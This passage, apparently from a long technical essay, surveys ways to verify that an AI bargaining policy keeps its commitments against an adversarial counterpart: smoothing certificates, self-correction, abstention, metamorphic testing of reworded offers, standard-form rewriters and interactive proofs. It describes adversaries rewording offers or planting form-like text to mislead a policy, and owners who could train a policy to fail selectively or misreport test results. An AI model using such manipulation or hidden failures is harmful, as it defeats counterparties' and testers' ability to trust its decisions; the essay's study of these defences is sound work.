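If A's policy keeps its floor in 99% of ordinary talks and σ is 0.5, B could cause a breach at most 9.2% of the time by altering 25 successive observations by 0.1 each. Those changes total 0.5, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. If B could make 100 such changes, the bound would rise to 37%. In the researchers' experiments, the certificates were useful for a single point of the video game Pong but did not scale to a full game. The bound also applies only if something keeps B's total changes within D, and nothing in ordinary talks does.

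### Certificates for language models

Researchers have begun to apply smoothing to language models, mostly for tasks with a few fixed answers. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) replace random words with synonyms, discard the versions whose meaning seems to have drifted, and then count the votes. Their method yields larger radii than earlier ones. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that ordinary models can be certified on certain tasks only to a limited extent. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that read both pictures and text, but only against changes to the picture.

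Some published certificates have turned out to be wrong. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested two existing methods on three mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of their many subnetworks. On 100 film-review sentences, standard attacks changed the model's answer inside the certified region for 33% to 39% of the certificates. A new method that also checks which subnetworks the model uses reduced this to between 0% and 12%, but it certified far fewer sentences.

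The paper attributes the problem to switching between subnetworks. Switching can't fully explain it, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem and the deletion bound above hold for any function, including one that switches. A likelier cause is that the methods masked only 20% of the words. A single changed word then stays visible in 80% of the copies, which is too many to certify anything without a further assumption. The methods estimate from samples how much a visible change affects the answer, and an attacker can look for words that affect it more than estimated. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found a similar weakness in SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Its guarantee relies on an assumption they say rarely holds in practice.

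Another obstacle is the number of runs smoothing takes, which is tens to hundreds of thousands per input according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) start from a version that takes 2,000 runs and replace most of them with a check that takes one, calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. The check limits how often, on average over future inputs, it approves an answer that an adversary has changed. The adversary can alter each input slightly, but the original inputs must come from the same distribution as the sample. B also writes the original offer, so for A this would bring back the weakness of an average guarantee.

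Smoothing has a further limit when the owner is the adversary. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an owner can corrupt every input in the neighbourhood of a chosen one. The majority answer is then wrong, and the certificate shows only that it is consistent.

### Correcting an answer with random questions

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a method that avoids this problem by asking about random inputs far from the one in question. It works for random self-reducible functions, where one can compute the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs.

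Suppose a program f agrees with a linear function on all but a fraction e of its inputs. For a linear function, the value at x is always the value at x + r minus the value at r. To find the value at x, the method picks r at random and computes

f(x + r) − f(r)

If the arithmetic wraps around like a clock's, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. f is therefore wrong on each with probability e, so the result is correct with probability at least 1 − 2e. This holds for every x, including those where f itself is always wrong.

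For example, suppose f should multiply by 3 and keep the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for five of the 100 inputs from 0 to 99. One of these is 30, where f returns 0 instead of 90. If r is 58, the method runs f on 30 + 58 = 88 and on 58, getting 64 and 74. The difference is −10, which wraps around to 90. At most ten of the 100 possible values of r lead to a wrong result, so the method is right at least 90% of the time. A majority of 11 independent attempts is wrong at most 0.03% of the time.

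Random tests can show that e is small, and the correction then turns that average into a guarantee for every input. This works even if the owner has hidden a trigger with cryptography, and nobody has to find the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to machine-learning models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. They make assumptions about the correct answers and the distribution of inputs, but none about the model they are correcting.

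Few bargaining policies have this structure. Whether A should accept 30 doesn't follow from whether it should accept 88 and 58, and nobody can add two messages to get a third whose right answer follows from theirs. A's valuation of packages might qualify, if the value of a package is a weighted sum of its quantities. A could then correct the network's valuation in this way and let ordinary code compare the result with 40, but a valuation that simple hardly needs a network. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that finds such relations automatically, for example for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. This may widen the range of uses somewhat.

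### Declining to decide

A policy may also be allowed to decline when it can't be sure of the right answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove guarantees for this case that hold even if an adversary who knows the whole system picks every test input.

The guarantee requires that the right answers follow some rule in a known class of limited complexity, and that the system receives a whole batch of inputs before answering any of them. The system first learns a rule from labelled examples. It then looks for another rule in the class that matches the learned rule on those examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It declines to answer the inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule disagrees on more than a small share of the batch. Because the true rule is also in the class and matches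 the examples, the learned rule can't be wrong on more than that share of the batch among the inputs the system still answers.

With n labelled examples and a batch of n inputs, that share is

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The complexity d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which rules in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. If A's rule weighs nine terms and compares the total with a limit, d is 10. With a million examples and δ = 5%, the share is about 2%. The system then errs on at most 2% of the batch, and the ordinary offers it declines also make up at most 2%. The researchers prove that the share can't in general shrink faster than √(d/n), so a tenfold improvement takes about 100 times as many examples.

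This would suit a business that answers thousands of customers overnight. If one wording works and many customers copy it, the system will decline it once it makes up more than 2% of the batch. But a single B with one large deal could still be among the 2%. For a rule as flexible as a large neural network, d is so large that the formula gives no useful limit.

Declining also has to honour the commitment. This is easy with a floor, because A can treat every declined offer as rejected and lose only some good deals that came in odd wording. If A has promised to accept any offer of 40 or more, turning down an unclear offer could be a breach. An owner who wanted to escape the promise could try to make every offer look unclear. If A has made both commitments, no automatic answer is safe, and A would have to ask B to restate the offer or pass it to a person.

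### Building the structure in

Testers can't establish most of these structures by running the policy. A network that is monotone under all but one of a billion wordings will almost certainly pass any random test of monotonicity. In a related result, *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that no finite, deterministic set of black-box tests can certify that an owner has removed a skill from a model. Self-correction is a partial exception, because random checks of whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) can show that f is close to linear. But the guarantee for every input comes from the correction step, which someone has to add.

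Formal verification can instead prove a property from the network's weights. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and Zhang, 2020) does this for monotonicity, but exact proofs are still feasible only for small networks. For larger ones, the owner has to put the structure into ordinary software around the network, such as the program that draws the wording, adds the noise or compares a number with a minimum. B can read that software line by line, and then only has to check that every offer passes through it.

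## Does the policy treat equivalent versions of an offer alike?

A's commitment concerns how much A receives, so the policy should be equally likely to accept an offer however B words it. For example, "You get 30" and "I keep 70" describe the same deal. Testers can't prove by running the policy that this holds for every wording, but they can look for pairs of equivalent messages that the policy accepts at different rates.

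Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it for programs whose output is hard to check. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists, but if every road runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination must give the same distance. Chen and colleagues also used tests that a program had passed, which testers usually set aside, to create new tests. In one example, a faulty search program correctly finds 25 in a sorted list but can't find its neighbours, 18 and 40. Each offer that A's policy rejects can likewise be the starting point for more tests.

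A metamorphic relation is a property that links several inputs to their outputs and must hold if the program is correct. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress that a violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows which output is wrong.

With a simple floor of 40, testers know that accepting 30 is a breach. Comparing equivalent versions of an offer helps most when they don't know the right answer. For example, a package with a price, a delivery date and a warranty might be worth 38 or 42 to A. Testers who can't tell which can still check that the policy gives the same answer when B lists the warranty first. They can also compare versions of an offer of 45, which A is free to accept or reject. If the policy accepts one version and rejects another, it hasn't broken its commitment, but testers have a reason to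 look for the same effect below 40.

### Relations for A's floor

Each row of the table describes one offer in two ways, assuming that a unit is worth $100. The policy should be equally likely to accept either version.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose share B names | "You get 35" | "I keep 65" |
| Units | "35 of the 100 units" | "35% of the total" |
| Currency | "$3,500" | The same amount in euros at today's rate |
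| Order of the issues | Share, delivery date, warranty | Warranty, delivery date, share |
| Names | Olsen makes the offer to Kumar | Kumar makes the offer to Olsen |
| Language | English | Gujarati |
| Preamble | None | Two paragraphs about the history of B's company |
| Payment | 35 now | 17.5 now and 18.2 in a year, if the interest rate is 4% |
| Scale of stated utilities | "Worth 35 points to you" | "Worth 3,500 points to you", with all A's other values also multiplied by 100 |

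The rescaling of utilities comes from an axiom in John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Utilities are numbers that express how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, and they have no natural unit or zero. Nash therefore required the outcome to stay the same if someone multiplies all of one side's utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them. His solution is the deal with the largest value of

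(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are the two sides' utilities from the deal, and d_A and d_B are their utilities if the talks fail. Multiplying A's utilities by 100 multiplies this product by 100 for every deal, so the same deal still comes first. A constant added to both u_A and d_A cancels out. Testers who rescale an offer also have to rescale A's floor, or 3,500 points will look like far more than 40.

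Testers can also compare offers that aren't equivalent. For example, they can check whether the policy accepts 30 more often than 35 in the same context. That would violate monotonicity, which the last section assumed to reduce the number of tests.

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) used such comparisons to test neural networks trained to play three simple games. In one game, the network drives a car along a two-lane highway. Some crashes are unavoidable, and telling them apart from mistakes normally requires working out the best possible driving. The test instead adds another car to the road. If the network crashes less often on the busier road, some of its crashes on the emptier road were avoidable, because the same driving would have worked there too. This method found an average of 553 of the 589 faulty situations that an exact calculation identified.

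They made only small changes, because a network that does well on one task will rarely do badly on a much easier one. For a similar reason, A's testers would probably find more violations by comparing an offer of 35 with one of 34 than with one of 5, which the policy will almost always reject. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to construct such pairs automatically in classical planning, where a formal model describes every action. Nobody has such a model of the messages B might write, so A's testers have to think of the relations themselves.

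### Comparing acceptance rates

A's testers could proceed as follows:

1. Draw seed offers below 40 from the test distribution.
2. Write each seed in every form on the list, and check that the terms haven't changed.
3. Run the policy many times on each version, always with the same history and memory.
4. Compare the number of acceptances for each reframing with the number for the plain wording. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording has no effect.
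5. Correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Rerun the reframing with the highest acceptance rate, and use only the new runs to estimate that rate.

Without repeated runs, testers can mistake chance for an effect of wording. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, made about 560,000 comparisons with three language models and found violations in 18% of them. When they repeated the comparisons that had shown violations nine more times each, only 28% of those showed a violation in all ten runs.

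The correction is necessary because 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm up to 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.42% for each of the 12. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. If the policy rejects the plain wording in all 100 runs, six acceptances in 100 runs of a reframing would count as a difference without a correction, while nine would be needed with Bonferroni.

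Someone who relies on the floor needs a different assurance, that no reframing on the list has an acceptance rate above B's threshold. Each reframing must then pass its own test at the 5% level. No correction for multiple tests is needed, because even if only one reframing is above the threshold, it would fail its test at least 95% of the time. With the earlier threshold of 9.1%, a reframing passes if the policy accepts it at most four times in 100 runs.

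### The mean and the maximum

Suppose the testers take 12 reframings of one offer of 30 and run each 100 times. The policy accepts one reframing 45 times, three others once each, and the remaining eight never. The mean acceptance rate is 4% (48 of 1,200 runs), but the highest rate for a single reframing is 45%.

Suppose again that B can return with an offer of 40 at a delay cost of 1. B will pick the reframing that works 45% of the time, so offering 30 is worth 0.45 × 70 + 0.55 × 59 = 63.95 to B, more than the 60 from an honest offer. A's average share then falls from 40 to at most 35.5. If B picked a reframing at random, the low offer would be worth only 0.04 × 70 + 0.96 × 59 = 59.44, and the floor would deter B.

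The mean also badly understates how much B must lose from delay for the floor to deter it. At the mean acceptance rate of 4%, the floor deters B if B loses more than 0.42 units from the delay. At a rate of 45%, B has to lose more than 8.2 units. Testers could lower the mean to 1% by adding 36 reframings that never work, but A would be no safer because B's best option would stay the same.

The highest observed rate tends to overstate the true rate for that reframing. If all 12 reframings had a true rate of 4%, the highest result from 100 runs of each would typically be about 7%, so the testers rerun the reframing that produced it. The highest rate can also understate how well B's best option works. If the testers had used 100 different seeds once each, a rate of 45% could mean that the reframing always works with 45 of them, and B would choose one of those. B can also combine reframings, for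 example by translating an offer and adding a preamble. There are 4,096 combinations of the 12 reframings, but a covering array, described earlier, can include every pair in seven tests.

### Experiments with reworded prompts

Differences as large as the one in this example do occur. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. A is always safe, but B is fatal if too few others choose it. The models chose B 4.3% of the time when the prompt told voters that they would survive if they chose A, and 68.8% of the time when it emphasised that everyone would survive if most people chose B. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100%, but DeepSeek's only from 25% to 35%. The prompts aren't perfectly equivalent, because the second only implies that A is always safe, so some of the shift may be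 a reasonable response to a vaguer prompt.

The story around a game can matter just as much. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) call two framings equivalent if they present the same actions and payoffs. They score a model by the largest difference in its behavior between any two equivalent framings, rather than by an average. They applied this idea to results read off an older study's published charts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in 300 runs when the prompt described a business meeting, but cooperated in about 296 of 300 when it described a conversation between friends. People might also treat a friend differently, for instance because they expect to meet again, so A's testers need to decide beforehand whether a claim of friendship is part of the offer.

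Much smaller changes can have a similar effect. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) studies games in which the prompt suggests a default choice. The same model can give the default a high probability under one wording of a sentence and almost none under a trivial rephrasing. If B presented 30 as the default, a good result with one wording would be poor evidence of how the policy would respond to another.

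Changing only the scale of the numbers also affects behaviour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, in 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. It multiplied all the stated penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged if only the penalties matter to the players. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, so averages over models hid much of the effect. When no stated penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when prompted to be selfish than when prompted to be cooperative. B might therefore get a different answer by stating the same offer as 0.03 thousand units instead of 30 units.

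*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared bargaining between AI models in four languages. One model proposed how to divide a fixed amount, and another accepted the division or left both with nothing. In 360 games per language, the models reached a deal 93.1% of the time in English, 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the Punjabi and Gujarati results differed significantly from the English one, but the Hindi result did not. The researchers didn't hold the offers fixed, and opening offers were lower in Punjabi. But the average opening offer was nearly the same in Gujarati (43.2%) as in English (43.3%), so lower offers probably don't explain the Gujarati result. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

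Tests of agents outside bargaining show smaller average effects. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents 20 tasks, such as booking a flight. It treated two instructions as equivalent if they should lead to the same end state, whatever the agent wrote along the way. This definition suits A's policy, which may word its rejections differently as long as it rejects. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of the tasks with the original instructions and 88.1% after Gupta reworded them and added distractions and mid-task corrections.

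de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, applied eight transformations to 19 science problems. The share of answers whose quality stayed about the same ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B. The researchers ran each version only once, with randomness switched on, so chance may explain part of this instability. They conclude that larger models are more fragile, but by this measure the larger model was more stable in two of the three families that they tested in two sizes.

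### Consistent answers can be wrong

A policy that always accepts 30 treats every version of the offer alike and passes every equivalence test. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which tests models on card games, notes that an agent that plays at random also passes tests of renaming and rescaling. A coin-tossing policy would even pass the monotonicity test, since it accepts 30 no more often than 35. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned policies, calls metamorphic relations necessary but not sufficient for correctness. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, about 27% of all comparisons passed although the model's original answer was wrong. A's testers therefore still have to count how often the policy accepts forbidden offers, however consistent it is.

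Testers also check only the relations they think of. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research on language tasks, none of them bargaining, and tried 36. The share of violations ranged from 0% to 80% across these, so a tester who picked the wrong few could have found almost no violations. Testers who work from lists of rewordings also miss the effects of pressure over several rounds, discussed earlier, because such pressure changes the history as well as the wording.

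Some reframings change the offer itself. When Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, a model asked to misspell a word turned "capital" into "apitpul". Translation errors can be harder to notice. The Arabic and Chinese prompts that Han and colleagues used describe penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward, so the researchers treat the five languages as five different prompts.

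In A's case, seven yearly payments of 5 are worth less than 35 paid now, and a later payment in euros exposes A to changes in the exchange rate. A policy that treats these versions differently may therefore have a good reason, but its owner could also cite such differences to excuse a real failure. The two sides can avoid this dispute if the commitment states, before any test is run, how to value instalments, currencies and conditions.

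### Rewriting offers into a standard form

A's owner can try to remove differences in wording before they reach the policy. A separate program, the rewriter, reads B's message and fills in a fixed form, such as "A's share: 30". The policy receives only the form, so any two messages that produce the same form have exactly the same chance of acceptance, even if nobody has tested either. If the form contains only a whole number, there are 40 forbidden offers, and about 2,500 clean runs cover all of them, as calculated earlier. The software must also keep B's timing and the history of the talks from the policy, or B can still use them to influence its decision.

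B would now try to mislead the rewriter, which will probably be another language model if B can write freely. Suppose B writes, "You receive 45, from which we deduct our usual fee of 15." If the rewriter records 45, the policy may accept, and A ends up with 30. If the policy always accepts 45 and B's delay cost is 1, such a message is worth sending if it misleads the rewriter more than 9.1% of the time, the same threshold as before. B might also include a sentence that looks like a completed form, like the planted instructions in Liu's negotiations.

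The rewriter is easier to test than the policy's judgement of a complicated offer, because testers know the right answer in advance. They can start from a completed form, generate thousands of messages that express it, and check that the rewriter recovers the same form from each. But 10,000 correct results would only show that the error rate is at most 0.03% on messages generated this way, and B may word an offer differently.

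The owner can remove much of B's incentive to mislead the rewriter by making the form the contract. The system sends the completed form back to B to sign, and the original message has no force. If the rewriter turned 30 into 45, B would owe A 45, so B has good reason to correct the mistake. The same step protects B if A has promised to accept 40 and the rewriter records 30.

However, the two sides can then agree only on terms that the form includes. If it has no field for the delivery date, B can offer 40 and deliver a year late. Adding fields solves this, but each new field multiplies the number of ways to fill in the form, so testers soon can't try them all, as with the earlier grids.

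## Can the policy's owner prove the claim to someone who can test less?

In the methods described so far, the testers do nearly all the work. A's owner knows the policy better and can probably use more computing power, but B has no reason to trust the owner's claims. Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, let someone in B's position benefit from the owner's work without trusting the owner. A powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier, who then accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

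A proof system must be complete and sound. It is complete if an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim, and sound if no prover, however powerful, can get the verifier to accept a false one. Each guarantee may fail with a small probability.

Suppose a wine merchant claims that two wines taste different, and a customer who can't tell them apart wants proof. The customer tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour, hides the result and asks the merchant which wine it is. If the wines do taste different to the merchant, he will answer correctly every time. If they are identical, he can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. The customer can therefore be convinced without tasting the difference.

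### Proving an average

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study how a model's owner can prove an average score. Suppose A's owner claims that the policy closes a deal in 60% of ordinary negotiations, but the true share is 58%. The verifier draws 40,000 situations and sends them to the owner, who runs the policy on each and reports the results. The verifier rejects the claim if the reported share is below 59%. To pass, the owner has to misreport about 1% of the results, and a verifier who reruns 400 of them at random will find at least one false result about 97% of the time. The two sides must fix the policy's random choices beforehand, because otherwise a rerun could differ from an honest report.

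In general, to detect a gap of g between the claim and the truth, the verifier needs about 1/g runs with this method instead of about 1/g². The verifier still has to draw about 1/g² situations if they come from real life, but only about 1/g if they come from a program whose random seed the two sides can set. The method helps most when each result takes a lot of work to score, for example because an expert has to read a transcript.

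The two sides' experts also have to agree fairly well. If their scores differ by κ on average, the gap g effectively shrinks to g − 2κ. With a gap of two percentage points and an average disagreement of half a point, the verifier has to score about four times as many results as with perfect agreement. If the disagreement reaches one point, the effective gap is zero and the method fails.

The owner's help saves the verifier almost no runs when checking A's floor. Without help, 10,000 runs with no breach show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most 0.03%. If the rate is 0.03% and the owner reports no breaches, each rerun has a 0.03% chance of exposing the lie, so the verifier still needs 10,000 runs for the same confidence. Couteau and colleagues prove that every protocol of this kind needs at least 1/g runs, up to a constant factor. Testing without the owner's help already matches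 this bound when the claimed rate is zero.

### Proving that a rule is nearly the best of its kind

Some commitments compare a policy with the alternatives. For example, A's owner might sell B a rule that predicts which customers will pay on time, and promise that no other rule of the same kind would do much better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues call checking such a claim PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning (*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, 2020).

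Let L(h) be the share of cases that a rule h gets wrong under some distribution, and L(H) the share that the best rule in a class H gets wrong. After questioning the prover, the verifier either rejects or outputs a rule h. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule it outputs must satisfy

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

This must hold whatever the prover does. If the prover is honest, the verifier must also output a rule instead of rejecting, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

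The verifier can estimate L(h) from about 1/ε² examples. L(H) is harder to estimate because it depends on every rule in the class. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time might be excellent or poor, depending on how well the other rules do.

The simplest protocol in the paper concerns rules with a single threshold, such as "customers who pay a deposit of at least t will pay on time". Suppose the owner's rule is wrong for 20% of customers. The owner sends two deposit sizes, a and b, with a no larger than b, and claims that 10% of customers pay a deposit below a but pay on time, and that another 10% pay a deposit of b or more but pay late. Any threshold of a or more is wrong about the first group, and any threshold below a is wrong about the second. Every single-threshold rule is therefore wrong for at least 10% of customers.

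The verifier draws a sample of customers and checks that both groups are as large as the owner claimed and that the owner's rule is wrong at most 20% of the time. This shows that the rule makes at most about twice as many errors as the best possible rule. The factor of two is a weakness of this protocol, because the owner can be sure of finding groups only half as large as the lowest possible error rate.

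With one threshold, the verifier needs as many examples to check the owner's claim as it would to find a good rule alone. It needs fewer when there are many thresholds, say one for each of d regions. The owner then sends two groups per region, and the verifier checks whether the whole list of claimed sizes fits the sample, without having to measure each group separately. The number of examples needed for this check grows roughly with √d, while the number needed to learn the thresholds grows with d.

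However, the original bound also grows with 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε² for learning. With ε = 0.1 and similar constants, verification would need fewer examples than learning only if there were tens of billions of thresholds. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, remove this drawback for a similar class, rules that output yes inside any of k intervals. Their verifier needs about √k/ε² examples and avoids the factor-of-two loss. With 10,000 intervals, it needs about a hundred times fewer examples than learning, ignoring constants. For rectangles in several dimensions, the number of examples grows with k to the power 6/7, so the reduction is much smaller.

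Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that verifying any class with VC dimension d, the measure of complexity introduced earlier, takes at least about √d/ε² examples if the protocol has to work for every distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that about 1/ε labelled examples are enough for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. This is compatible with the lower bound because the paper assumes that each input always has the same label, while the lower bound comes from cases where the labels are partly random. The paper also shows that when a rule depends on only k of n features and inputs are drawn uniformly, the number of examples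 the verifier needs doesn't depend on n.

In several of these protocols, the prover also has a better kind of access, because it can look up the right answer for any input while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier hides one example whose answer it already knows in a list of questions it sends to the prover. If the list has 100 questions, a prover that lies about one of them has a 99% chance of going undetected. If it lies once in each of 300 such lists, the chance of going undetected every time falls to 5%.

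Researchers call some of these protocols "distribution-free", which could mislead someone in A's position. The term means that the protocol works whatever distribution the examples come from, but its conclusion still applies only to that distribution. If an adversary later sends B only customers that the rule misjudges, the rule can be wrong every time even though the proof was sound.

### Proving that no input causes a breach

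A's commitment covers every low offer B can make, so the owner would ideally prove that no input makes the policy breach. Adi Shamir showed around 1990 that interactive proofs can settle any question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Trying every input in turn needs little memory, so an interactive proof of the owner's claim exists in principle. If the policy randomises, the owner could instead prove that no input makes b(s) exceed the earlier threshold of 9.1%, because a program can calculate b(s) from the network's probabilities.

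The sumcheck protocol, on which such proofs rely, works on a small example. Suppose a toy policy sees three features of an offer of 30: whether there is a deadline (x₁), a legal cap (x₂) and a draft contract (x₃). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The policy accepts only if there is a deadline and a legal cap but no draft contract, so

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂(1 − x₃)

is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. Adding up f over all eight inputs gives the number of breaching inputs, which is 1. The owner falsely claims that it is 0. All the arithmetic wraps around at 101, so 101 counts as 0.

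1. The verifier asks for the sum of f over x₂ and x₃, written as a formula in x₁. The true formula is x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the false claim, so the owner sends the formula 0 instead. The verifier checks that 0 + 0 matches the claimed total, and picks a random number for x₁, say 37.
2. The verifier asks for the sum over x₃ with x₁ = 37, as a formula in x₂. The true formula is 37x₂. The values at 0 and 1 must now add up to what the owner's last formula gives at 37, which is 0, so the owner sends 0 again. The verifier picks 58 for x₂.
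3. The verifier asks for f with x₁ = 37 and x₂ = 58, as a formula in x₃. The true formula is 37 × 58 × (1 − x₃), or 25(1 − x₃) after wrapping around. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 25 instead of the required 0, so the owner has to send 0 once more. The verifier picks 12 for x₃.
4. The verifier calculates f(37, 58, 12) without the owner's help. It is 25 × (1 − 12) = −275, which wraps around to 28. The owner's last formula gives 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

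No offer has a deadline of 37, but the formula for f still has a value there. The protocol works because two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier misses a false formula only if its random number is that point. In the first round, the owner's false formula, 0, equals the true formula, x₁, only at 0. A less obvious false formula, 1 − 2x₁, also has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 0, but it equals x₁ only at 34. Over three rounds, the owner has at most a 3 in 101 chance of having a false claim accepted. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime near 2 × 10¹⁸ instead, the chance is about one in 10¹⁸. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) checks the protocol with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

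With n features, the verifier needs n rounds and one calculation of f instead of 2ⁿ tests. The verifier must have the formula, because running the policy on real offers would never give the value at (37, 58, 12). For a neural network, both sides would need access to the weights and would have to translate the network's arithmetic into a formula of this type, with extra variables for the intermediate results.

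The honest owner has the difficult job of adding up f over all the inputs to write the first formula. With 50 yes/no features and a billion calculations a second, that takes 13 days. With 100 features, it takes about 40 trillion years, and even a 20-word message contains more information than 100 yes/no features.

No protocol can let honest owners complete the proof quickly for every network unless there is a fast way to solve the satisfiability problem, which is the problem of finding out whether a given circuit has a breaching input. With such a protocol, one could solve it quickly by running the prover and the verifier together. A fast solution would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

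The claim may be easier to prove for a policy built with a simple structure, because its owner may be able to check huge sets of inputs at once. *iSMC* (2026) describes a program that does this for systems with a finite number of states. It represents large sets as compact diagrams and adds interactive certificates so others can check its answers. Trained networks that read free text rarely have such a structure.

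### Proving each decision

The owner can avoid the exponential work by proving something about each decision as the policy makes it. Lecture slides by Jin (2024) describe such proofs for ordinary computations, from 2008 work by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The prover needs only reasonable time, and the verifier's time grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an answer together with a proof that it is correct. A fixed program checks the proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that these models have the standard soundness guarantee, but that completeness holds only over a distribution of inputs. The model may therefore fail to prove some correct answers, but nobody can prove a wrong one, except with a small probability.

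This suits A's floor well. Suppose B offers a contract for 10,000 deliveries, and both sides have agreed on a long calculation of what such a contract is worth to A. A neutral program counts an acceptance only if it comes with a proof that the contract is worth at least 40. B then finds a wording that makes the policy accept a contract worth 30. Because the contract is not worth at least 40, no proof will pass, even if B writes it with unlimited computing power. The program checks only the terms and the proof, so B gains nothing by controlling the wording, timing and history.

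B may still pass a false proof by chance. If each false proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing and B can make a million attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Checking each proof twice with fresh random numbers lowers the chance per attempt to one in a trillion.

Such proofs are much weaker when the commitment requires A to act. A's policy could break a promise to accept any contract worth 40 by failing to produce a proof, as with declining unclear offers. Completeness holds only over a distribution, so the owner could have trained the policy to fail on the contracts the owner wants to escape.

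Threats have the same weakness unless the threat is to do nothing. A's floor is safe because there is no deal without a proof. But suppose A threatens to report B to a regulator if B offers less than 40. If B offers 30 and the policy does nothing, there is no output for anyone to check. Requiring a proof can stop a forbidden acceptance from counting, but it can't make the policy carry out a threat. The two sides could instead have a neutral program send the report unless B proves that the offer was worth at least 40, but the threat would then depend on that program rather than on A's policy.

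Proofs also become harder when the answer depends on human judgment. Suppose a lawyer has to judge what each of a contract's 500 clauses is worth to A. If a single clause can change the answer, the lawyer may have to read them all, however helpful the prover is. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no proof system of this kind works for every computation that relies on an outside source, such as the lawyer's judgment.

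They construct proofs for computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgments change. If a wrong result would require misjudging at least 5% of the clauses, the lawyer has a 95% chance of catching it by checking 59 clauses picked at random. But B drafts the contract and can put the whole loss in one clause. The two sides would have to rule this out beforehand, for example by limiting how much any clause can cost A.

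The same paper discusses debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Debate can work even when the answer depends on human judgment, but the two models must be equally capable and one of them must be truthful.

### When the verifier is also a trained network

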